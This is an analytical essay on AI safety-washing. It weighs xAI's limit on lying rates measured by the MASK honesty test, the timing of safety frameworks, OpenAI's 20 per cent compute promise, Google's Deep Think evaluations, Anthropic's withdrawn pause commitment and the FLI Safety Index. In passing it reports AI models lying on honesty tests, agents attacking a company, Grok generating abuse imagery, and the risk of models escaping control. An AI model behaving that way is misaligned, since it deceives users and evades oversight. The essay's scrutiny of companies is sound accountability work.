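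xAI's next results were closer to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for another xAI model, lists a rate of 47 per cent with reasoning on and 63 per cent with it off. xAI's rule did not specify whether the limit applied to each mode, so it is unclear whether the second figure was another breach.

Gallagher reports that the later Grok 4.1 Thinking had "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold", but 0.49 is the dishonesty rate in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The model therefore lied on 49 per cent of the questions and passed. xAI calculates honesty as one minus the rate of lying, so a model with an honesty rate of 49 per cent would have lied on 51 per cent and failed.

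The new model passed by one point, which is less than the typical effect of chance, so the pass means little. It also lied more often than the older Grok 4, whose rate was 43 per cent. xAI put both figures in a table, but in the text it wrote only that training the model to be honest reduces how often it lies. That may be true compared with the same model before the training, but a reader who skipped the table would not learn that the rate was higher than Grok 4's.

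xAI kept the limit when xAI (2025) revised the framework that December. Meanwhile the test was changing. For Grok 4.20, in April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 27 per cent on "a modified version" of MASK, without describing the modification. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under the company's new name, the rate is 1.9 per cent on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts a model as lying if it is obviously playing a role.

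There is a good argument for that correction, because an actor reading a salesman's lines isn't deceiving anyone. But 1.9 per cent and 71.9 per cent aren't comparable, because the two tests count different things as lies. A 50 per cent limit that meant something on the old test would mean almost nothing on the new one. To preserve its breach condition, a company that changes a test needs to run both versions side by side once and then reset the limit.

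Meeting xAI's limit on MASK would not have shown that a model was safe, either. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, MASK has "almost nothing to do with" the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model. If that is right, xAI set a limit that anyone could check but that had little to do with the danger it was supposed to control. An exact limit on the wrong quantity can itself be safety-washing, because it makes a company look rigorous.

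Even so, xAI's rule was easier to check than OpenAI's. Anyone who compared two short documents could see that xAI's score of 71.9 was above its limit of 50, whereas the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on what OpenAI had meant by a clause. Gallagher puts OpenAI's case under the heading "Evading the rules" and xAI's under "Ignoring the rules". xAI got the harsher description partly because its rule was clear and it published the score that showed it had broken the rule.

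Company lawyers already had reason to keep commitments minimal, and xAI's experience gives them another reason to avoid numerical ones. Critics who want precise commitments therefore have to give companies some credit for making them, even while condemning a company that breaks one. Otherwise readers will be even less able to judge from a document's vagueness whether a company is safety-washing.

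### When flexible wording is justified

The usual defence of vague wording is that the science is not mature enough for anything better. Microsoft makes this defence openly in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), saying that it expects to revise the document "significantly over time" and wrote it to be flexible so that the company can adopt better tests and methods as they develop.

Rigid rules can also distort the measurements they depend on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could have forced the company to slow down while its rivals continued. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But when reaching a threshold would trigger burdensome requirements, a company has a motive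 to find that its model has not reached it, or that the test needs correcting.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that loose wording may be appropriate when a framework is meant to help a company learn how to manage risk, but that it defeats the purpose when the framework is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. They found that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn. A company can fairly describe its framework as a working document for its own staff, but it can't then offer the same document to legislators as proof that it has made binding commitments.

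The defence holds where nobody yet knows how to be precise. Even combined, the best provisions from all twelve companies would earn only 39 per cent for risk analysis, and measures against loss of control are still a research problem. The defence doesn't extend to governance, where the methods already exist. Banks have long had internal auditors and risk committees, and an AI company could appoint them without new technical research. The best governance provisions combined would earn 75 per cent, but the median company got 20 per cent.

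The defense that the science is immature also fails when a company replaces precise wording with vague wording without giving a reason. Google DeepMind gave a figure of "2x" in one version of its document and dropped it in the next, although the science of measuring AI had not become less mature in between. It may have found that the figure was wrong, but then it could have published a better one or explained the difficulty. xAI first said it would notify the authorities immediately and later said only that it might notify them, a change with no obvious connection to science.

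Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards, and points to accounting, where an independent board writes the rules that auditors apply. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to set the best standards and that technologists should lead. These positions are compatible if the independent board employs technologists and can revise its rules quickly.

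A company that is uncertain about the science can still make a promise that readers can tell it has broken. It might write: "We do not yet know how to measure long-range autonomy. We will publish a test by 1 June, and until then we will treat every model with High cyber capability as if it also had long-range autonomy." Readers could check whether the company met the date and treated its models this way without knowing what the test will be. OpenAI already reasoned this way about hacking when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model was. For autonomy, where its tests were less reliable, it did not apply the extra safeguards because it had no evidence that the model needed them.

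## Does the timing of a document show that it is positioning?

The date of a safety document supports a charge of safety-washing only if a sincere company would have been less likely to choose it. Critics argue that a company that publishes shortly before a summit, a new law or a share sale wrote the document to position itself with the officials or investors who would be watching. But a company can write for an audience and still mean what it says, and a sincere company that wants to influence a summit also has to publish before it starts.

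### How often a document lands near an event by chance

Suppose ten events a year matter to an AI company, such as summits, elections, new laws and funding rounds, and a critic treats any document published in the 14 days before one of them as suspicious. If these windows never overlap, they cover 140 days, or about 38 per cent of the year. If a sincere company publishes on random days, about 38 per cent of its documents will therefore look suspicious.

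Suppose also that a company that is safety-washing publishes inside a window 70 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio for a document published inside a window is then 0.70 ÷ 0.38, or about 1.8, and a reader who started at even odds should put the probability of safety-washing at about 65 per cent. Critics seldom mention documents published outside every window. These have a ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.5, and should lower the same reader's estimate from even odds to about 33 per cent.

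The result depends heavily on how many events the critic counts and how wide the windows are. A washing company would reach 70 per cent if it timed about half of its documents on purpose and published the rest at random. The table keeps that assumption and changes the windows:

| Events and windows | Share of the year covered | Washing company inside a window | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
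|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 events, 14 days each | 19% | 61% | 3.2 | 76% |
| 10 events, 14 days each | 38% | 70% | 1.8 | 65% |
| 20 events, 14 days each | 77% | 89% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 10 events, 30 days each | 82% | 91% | 1.1 | 53% |

If a critic checks a document's date against twenty events, or allows a month-long window around each event, most publication dates will fall near an event, so the coincidence is very weak evidence of positioning. A critic who picks the event after seeing the date has the same problem, because they are in effect using a very long list of events.

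A pattern across many documents would be much better evidence. If a company published 20 documents on dates it was free to choose, and 14 of them fell inside the original windows, the combined ratio would be (0.70 ÷ 0.384)¹⁴ × (0.30 ÷ 0.616)⁶, or about 60, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 98 per cent. Anyone could make this count from public dates if they listed the events first.

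Inferring positioning from timing means assuming that sincere companies publish on random days, but often they can't, because they have government deadlines to meet too. If 95 per cent of both sincere companies and those positioning themselves publish in the fortnight before a deadline, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the timing doesn't help distinguish them.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. According to a UK government press release, the frameworks would set out when a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable".

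The many frameworks published early that month were therefore what the governments had asked for, and their timing is not evidence against the companies that published them. Some companies had started well before anyone set a deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first of these policies to September 2023, eight months before Seoul.

A company that signed and then published nothing is more suspicious than one that published on time, because it had already received whatever credit there was for signing in front of two governments. The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the sixteen original signatories had not kept every part of the promise, and warned against letting companies benefit from the reputation such promises bring without keeping them. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 METR counted frameworks from twelve of the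 twenty. Six had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

xAI did publish something. xAI (2025) dated its draft framework 10 February, the day of the deadline, and left most of the important numbers blank. For a test of practical virology, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, the draft gives the threshold as "X% (e.g. 15%)". It limits lying on the honesty test MASK to "<X%", with 50 per cent as an example, and six months later that example became the rule that Grok Code Fast 1 broke. xAI also expected the draft to apply only to "future models not currently in development", so it restricted no model that xAI was selling or training at the time.

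The date is better evidence of positioning in xAI's case, because it is hard to explain why the company published its draft then without the summit. If xAI had been writing a policy for its own staff, it could have waited until it had chosen its thresholds. However, it marked the document as a draft and promised an updated version within three months, which an honest company that had started late might also do.

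xAI then missed its own date of 10 May, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. It published the fuller framework on 20 August, 102 days late. The delay suggests that the summit had supplied much of the urgency. But no summit was near in August, and a company that cared only about Paris would have had little reason to finish the document at all.

### A framework for California

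Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before California's SB 53 began requiring frontier developers to publish such a document. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, objects that this legally binding framework is vague and much thinner than the company's detailed but voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no legal force. Gallagher says the framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

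Anthropic says its new compliance framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy have different purposes. According to *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the framework is for complying with SB 53 and other regulations. It covers cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, loss of control, model security and incident response. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. The company also says that much of the new framework grew out of practices it had followed for years.

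The date doesn't help a reader choose between these accounts, because Anthropic needed a published framework by 1 January whether it was sincere or not. xAI dated its revised framework 31 December, the day before the deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply, so a critic who finds last-minute publication suspicious should suspect Anthropic less than the others.

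Gallagher's complaint about the content is stronger, because the law fixed the date but left Anthropic a lot of choice about what to make binding. Anthropic could answer that a company will write down fewer ambitious plans if a regulator can punish it for changing them. That is a reasonable motive for keeping two documents, but it means the public can't rely on the more ambitious one.

### Amodei's essays and the share listing

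Critics have made the most of timing in the case of Amodei's two essays on pacing the frontier, which appeared on either side of Anthropic's stock market listing. The dates are as follows:

- **June 2026:** Anthropic confidentially filed a draft registration for the share sale, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.
- **12 September:** Amodei published the first essay.
- **26 October:** Anthropic made its registration public, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows. This was 44 days after the essay.
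- **19 November:** The shares began trading, 68 days after the essay.
- **30 November:** Amodei published the second essay, 11 days after trading began.

凤凰网's *阿莫迪的响指* (2026), a commentary in Chinese, accepts that Amodei had good reasons for alarm but argues that they don't explain why he published in September. It points instead to the "quiet period" before a listing, when American rules limit how a company can promote itself, and to Anthropic's slowing growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly rose by $17 billion from April to May, $13 billion from May to June, and $5 billion from June to July. The commentary suggests that a leading company might want a speed limit to make its lead permanent, though it allows that the danger may also be real.

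Neither essay appeared in the fortnight before the public filing or the first day of trading. To include the September essay, a critic needs a 68-day window, and ten windows of that length would total 680 days, nearly two years. The critic could fairly reply that the largest share sale in history deserves a long window of its own, which would cover only 19 per cent of the year. But Amodei publishes often, and had already released a 20,000-word essay in January, which Kahn (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June. If his four essays of 2026 had come out on random days, the chance of at least one landing in that window would have been about 56 per cent (1 − 0.814⁴).

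There were also other reasons to publish in September. "The timing was not subtle," wrote Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, which treats Anthropic's warnings as marketing. But the recent events Trent lists include Jacob Coxon's resignation, a public reply from Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, that Coxon was correct, and the OpenAI agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A chief executive would have had to respond to these events within days even without a share sale. The idea was also not new. Anthropic had asked developers in June to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, as reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A determined critic could find that date suspicious too, because the confidential filing was also made in June.

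If Anthropic had warned about AI's dangers to sell shares, those warnings should have been prominent in its prospectus. The prospectus does warn that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". This counts against the theory that Anthropic was using fear to attract investors, although a prospectus, which lawyers write, is more cautious than a chief executive's essay.

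It better fits another suspicion, that Anthropic gave the public and its investors different impressions of how much it would sacrifice for safety. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as ruling out any pacing by Anthropic alone, apart from letting in outside evaluators, and thought Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve itself. In the November essay, Amodei called for speed limits to prevent "full" self-improvement. These positions are compatible if the limits bind every company, but someone who read only the prospectus would get a rather different idea of Anthropic's plans from someone who read only the essay.

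On the day trading began, Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He also told CNBC that a company able to drive at 200 miles an hour might choose 90, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). He named the specific sacrifices in the second essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

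Anthropic announced these measures only after the sale. A shareholder might ask why, but the timing is slight evidence against safety-washing, because a company that talked about safety only to sell shares would have had less reason to delay a model once it had sold them. The effect is small, since the share price still mattered to the people in charge. NPR reports that each founder held a stake worth more than $20 billion, and that other employees could sell at most a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

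The more obvious audience for the November essay was Congress, where control was about to change hands. Amodei did not hide this, since the essay outlines a law.

### Better evidence from dates

A document's date is better evidence of positioning when outsiders also know what the company had ready beforehand. An internal draft might show that a company finished an essay in May and held it until its bankers wanted it published. That would establish positioning, though the essay could still be sincere. Holding back a finished safeguard to announce it at a summit would be much worse, because users would go without protection in the meantime. Holding back an alarming test result until after a share sale would be strong evidence of deception. A company could also defend itself with drafts showing that it had settled on a policy before it expected the event.

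Outsiders can more easily check whether a company withdraws a promise after the event is over. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of washing companies do this within a year without giving a reason, and 5 per cent of sincere ones do. An unexplained withdrawal would then be six times as likely from a washing company, and seeing one would raise a 50 per cent probability of washing to about 86 per cent.

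Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause isn't a clear example, even though it came soon after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic had made the promise in 2023, more than two years before the law took effect, and it published its reasons for dropping it. Gallagher quotes one reason from its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who said that Anthropic couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

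xAI's two frameworks fit the pattern better. The promises on outside testing and on notifying the authorities, which it weakened without explanation in August, came from the draft it had dated to the Paris deadline. In the same draft, xAI had written that it "would" shut down a dangerously risky system, where the August version has only "may". It did fill in the missing limit on lying in the same revision, so the August framework was not weaker in every respect, but xAI had made its firmest promises about emergencies when governments were waiting for the document and softened them six months later.

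## Did the companies do what their documents said?

A mismatch between promise and conduct is the easiest sign of safety-washing for outsiders to check. Critics must use judgement to call a document vague and guess at why it was published when it was, but anyone can compare a dated promise with a dated event. A mismatch is also more direct evidence for the charge, which requires conduct that falls short of the impression a company gives. The usual obstacles are private company records and promises that can be read in more than one way.

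### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The White House set no penalties and did not arrange for anyone to monitor compliance.

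Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies:

1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in the White House's own words, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats.
2. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they searched what the company itself had published by the end of 2024.
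3. Two researchers scored every pair independently. They agreed on 363 of them, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.
4. A company got the point only if its own documents were enough to show that it had done what the indicator described.

OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80.0, Google 76.7 and Microsoft 73.3. The average was 53.3 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3. The averages also varied widely by commitment:

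| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

Wang and colleagues give both figures for model weights because they score Palantir as zero in one place and 100 per cent in another. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. The top figure of 92 per cent is inflated because many companies that make no audio or images got a full score for marking them. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 83.9 per cent.

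A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public proof, but a company could have kept the commitment in private. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security also has a reason to keep the details from thieves, so the security score, the lowest in the table, is among the weakest evidence of a broken promise. Still, at least one company published enough to satisfy each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

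The method can also be too generous. The researchers excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so a company that announced a safety programme and then underfunded it would keep its point. They also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All sixteen companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but companies also report this to sell their models. The scores therefore can't show whether signing the commitments changed what the companies did.

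### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI, the study's top scorer, had meanwhile run into trouble over a separate promise. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Researchers at an AI company compete for compute, the computing power needed to train and run models, so promising a precise share of it made the announcement look like much more than a statement of concern.

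OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining 25 or so members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI reviewed the team's computing budget every quarter, and executives routinely refused requests for more between reviews. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

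Anonymous people who had wanted more compute might exaggerate how little they got, but two former employees said similar things under their own names. Leike wrote that his team had "sometimes" struggled for compute. Saunders (2024) testified to the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Some of these people may also have spoken to Kahn, so the accounts may not all be independent.

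It is less clear that OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. One of Kahn's sources listed several possibilities, which would have entitled the work to very different amounts in the first year:

| Reading of the promise | Share due in the first year |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent in each of the four years | 20% |
| 5 per cent a year, adding up to 20 | 5% |
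| Very little for three years and the rest in the fourth | 1% or 2% |

If the sources are right, OpenAI broke the promise on the first reading. On the last reading, it could have given the team almost nothing and still have until July 2027 to catch up. But if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it would have had good reason to tell the researchers, who needed to plan their experiments.

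The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As a hypothetical example, if its total later grew tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2 per cent of the new total. Many people understood the promise to be much larger. Senators who asked about it in 2024 referred to "20 percent of its computing resources" and requested the actual percentage if OpenAI did not plan to honour the promise (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*).

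OpenAI gave two explanations. When the team closed, the company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). That summer its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the senators that OpenAI would keep allocating 20 per cent to "safety-related research over multiple years", as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) put it. OpenAI added that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company, not just one team.

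The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so critics who say it promised the whole 20 per cent to that team are overstating the promise. However, OpenAI promised the compute for "superintelligence alignment", and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If Kwon's "safety-related research" includes that existing work, OpenAI could reach 20 per cent partly by counting things it was already doing.

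Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began, which matters for judging OpenAI's intent. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and then lost influence after Altman returned. A promise that OpenAI meant to keep could have failed this way, because nobody left had enough standing to defend the team's budget. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, OpenAI was taking credit for the promise while withholding the resources, which is much closer to safety-washing.

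OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing how much compute it had secured by 5 July 2023 and how much of that compute researchers have since used on superintelligence alignment. Even on the most lenient reading, the deadline is July 2027, when the four years end.

### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 reasoning mode for hard problems in science and engineering. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports that the new version scored 84.6 per cent on the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

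Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which was then in force, required evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" (quoted in Gallagher). A score 2.7 times as high would almost certainly count as a material increase.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said it had also "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

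A week after updating Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's results. The commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* calls the updated Deep Think a "runtime configuration" of Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning the same model run with different settings. Gallagher infers that for seven days people could use an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to tests of the model's predecessor.

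That inference looks right, but Gallagher leaves out something important in Google's favour. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which came out with the new model, the company reported a full evaluation under its framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode". Google therefore did publish new risk evaluations, a week after people could use the update. The results included the following:

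- **Weapons:** Deep Think gave accurate information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but not enough on the critical stages to reach Google's threshold for a dangerous capability.
- **Hacking:** Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro. It reached the early-warning level, as its predecessor had, but not the threshold itself, and using Deep Think did not make it more capable.
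- **AI research:** On a set of research tasks, Deep Think scored 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance, up from Gemini 3 Pro's 1.04. In one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Its average was still below the early-warning level.
- **Awareness of its situation:** Deep Think succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, but its results on others were uneven.

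Whether Google broke its rule depends on when it ran these tests. The passage Gallagher quotes covers evaluating an update, not publishing the results before release. If Google finished testing before 12 February, it kept that part of its framework. If it tested afterwards, it released a much stronger model before checking it for dangers, and the reassuring results would not excuse that. The model card gives no test dates, though Google's second reply suggests at least some of the testing came before the launch.

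The first reply is harder to defend. Google did build Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, so the spokesperson may have been speaking imprecisely, or may not have known what was behind the update. The company also had an ordinary commercial reason not to reveal a model it was about to announce. But anyone who relied on the reply would have believed that tests of a weaker model covered the stronger one.

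Google revised the framework on 17 April, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the revision clarifies when and how the company reassesses new versions of a model. It is unclear whether the Deep Think episode prompted this change.

### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause

Anthropic itself announced its departure from an earlier commitment. Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would pause if one of its models reached a dangerous capability before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which Anthropic released in February 2026, made delay depend on its rivals too, since the company no longer promises to delay if it believes it has lost its "significant lead".

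Holden Karnofsky defended the change by arguing that the old rule pressured Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. That pressure matters most when a test result is borderline and staff could honestly decide either way. If he is right, readers have reason to be more careful with Anthropic's earlier findings that its models fell below a threshold. His argument also supports the less drastic remedy of keeping the pause and letting an outside evaluator decide whether a model had reached the threshold. The new condition creates a similar pressure, since Anthropic can now avoid a delay by concluding that its competitors are close behind. That judgement is probably harder to check than a capability test, because it depends on what rivals have not yet released.

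Jared Kaplan argued that Anthropic could not bind itself while its competitors carried on. How convincing this is depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model, so a pause at Anthropic achieves little if a rival's model gives the same help. The argument is weaker for models that might escape human control, because each additional model is another chance for something to go wrong. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, to use an invented figure, two models would carry a risk of 1.99 per cent (1 − 0.99²), and a pause by Anthropic would almost halve that risk even if its rival continued.

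Anthropic had reason to expect competition in 2026, since it already had rivals when it wrote its first policy in 2023. That policy allowed it to ignore a pause only in an extreme emergency. Gallagher points out that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that frontier models are so expensive to train that even a company founded for safety must satisfy its investors and computing suppliers, who will not accept a promise that costs them their returns.

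That prediction came true, but it could have done so without anyone being insincere. Perhaps Anthropic wrongly expected other companies or governments to adopt similar rules before its own became burdensome. Or it may have made the promise expecting to drop it if it ever constrained the company. In either case, Anthropic benefited for more than two years from the reputation that came with the promise.

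Anthropic explained the rewrite openly, so the rewrite is weak evidence of whether the company was safety-washing or sincere. If, to use invented figures, half of safety-washing companies would eventually drop such a promise and publish their reasons, and 40 per cent of sincere companies would do so under the same competitive pressure, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25. That would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of safety-washing from 50 per cent to about 56. Internal records from 2023 would be better evidence, especially if they showed whether Anthropic's leaders had planned for the cost of a pause.

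Readers can also watch how Anthropic uses its new condition. If it states in advance which competitors count and how it measures its lead, outsiders will be able to check whether it follows those definitions. The charge of safety-washing will get much stronger if Anthropic mentions its lead only when a delay would be inconvenient.

### Breaking, narrowing and rewriting a promise

Critics often list these cases together as broken promises, but a company can disappoint its readers without breaking a rule. What it did instead also reveals something about the document it started with:

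| What the company did | Example | What this shows about the original document |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | xAI released a coding model that exceeded its limit on lying | The rule was clear, but whoever approved the release did not treat it as binding |
| Read the rule narrowly | OpenAI limited which models needed extra safeguards when it released GPT-5.3-Codex | The wording allowed a smaller promise than many readers thought they had been given |
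| Rewrote the rule | Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause | The rule was demanding enough to be a burden, and nothing stopped the company from withdrawing it |

A narrow reading is more credible if the company published it before it became useful. By that standard, OpenAI can defend spreading the 20 per cent over many teams better than it can defend counting every kind of safety research, because it had mentioned only the first in 2023. Google's case doesn't fit neatly into the table, because it may have followed its rule and then described poorly what it had done.

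Rewriting a rule is more honest than secretly ignoring it, since customers and employees at least learn that they can no longer rely on it. But the effect on the public can be the same, because a promise to pause gives no protection if the company withdraws it before it would have to pause. For this reason, Gallagher considers Anthropic's case the most important of those the Midas Project examined, though not the worst. A law that only requires companies to follow their own published rules can't prevent them from rewriting those rules.

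### The Safety Index

Single cases may mislead if critics choose only the bad ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using company documents, research, press reports and test results gathered up to 3 June 2026. The Institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The Institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas.

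The published grades for three of those areas show how far paperwork and conduct can diverge:

| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | C- |
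| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute also gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage, but a C fits the scale it used for the other companies, where a C+ starts at 2.3.

Safety Frameworks is the area most concerned with paperwork, since the experts judged published policies. Risk Assessment covers the tests that companies carried out, and Current Harms covers test results, safeguards, incidents and military use. The latter two contain 15 of the 37 indicators but make up only a third of the overall grade, because all six areas count equally. The other three areas mix conduct with paperwork. Under Information Sharing, for example, the experts considered whether a company had signed various codes and whether it had answered the Institute's questionnaire.

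Paperwork does not seem to explain the ranking. Converting the letter grades for Risk Assessment and Current Harms back into numbers and averaging them gives Anthropic 2.5, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 2.15, Meta 1.0, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud 0.85, xAI and DeepSeek 0.35, and Mistral 0. Apart from the ties, this is the same order as the full ranking. But a company's reputation may have influenced the experts' grades in every area.

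Individual companies look quite different when judged by their conduct rather than their documents. xAI got a D for its framework, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none. But xAI failed on Current Harms, while the two Chinese companies each got a C-. One expert cited reports that xAI's Grok had generated sexual abuse images of children. The experts also compared companies' whistleblowing policies with how they had treated people who spoke up. They found inconsistencies at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, most sharply at Meta, which had enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

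The Future of Life Institute concluded that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. One expert thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's framework still got the highest grade, partly because it provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

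The *Index* also contains a direct charge of safety-washing, about the narrow range of dangers that companies test for. The charge was that companies were "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they differed only marginally on the largest risks. Advertising test results this way could mislead customers even if every result were accurate.

Even the areas closest to conduct depend heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not verify individual claims and assumed that official reports were truthful. The benchmark results in Current Harms are more independent, but a safety score can rise simply because a model has become more capable, as Ren and colleagues found for several other tests. The Institute is also a campaigner, and one of its indicators records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists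 broadly agree that it is safe. A company could decline to sign that call and still test its models carefully.

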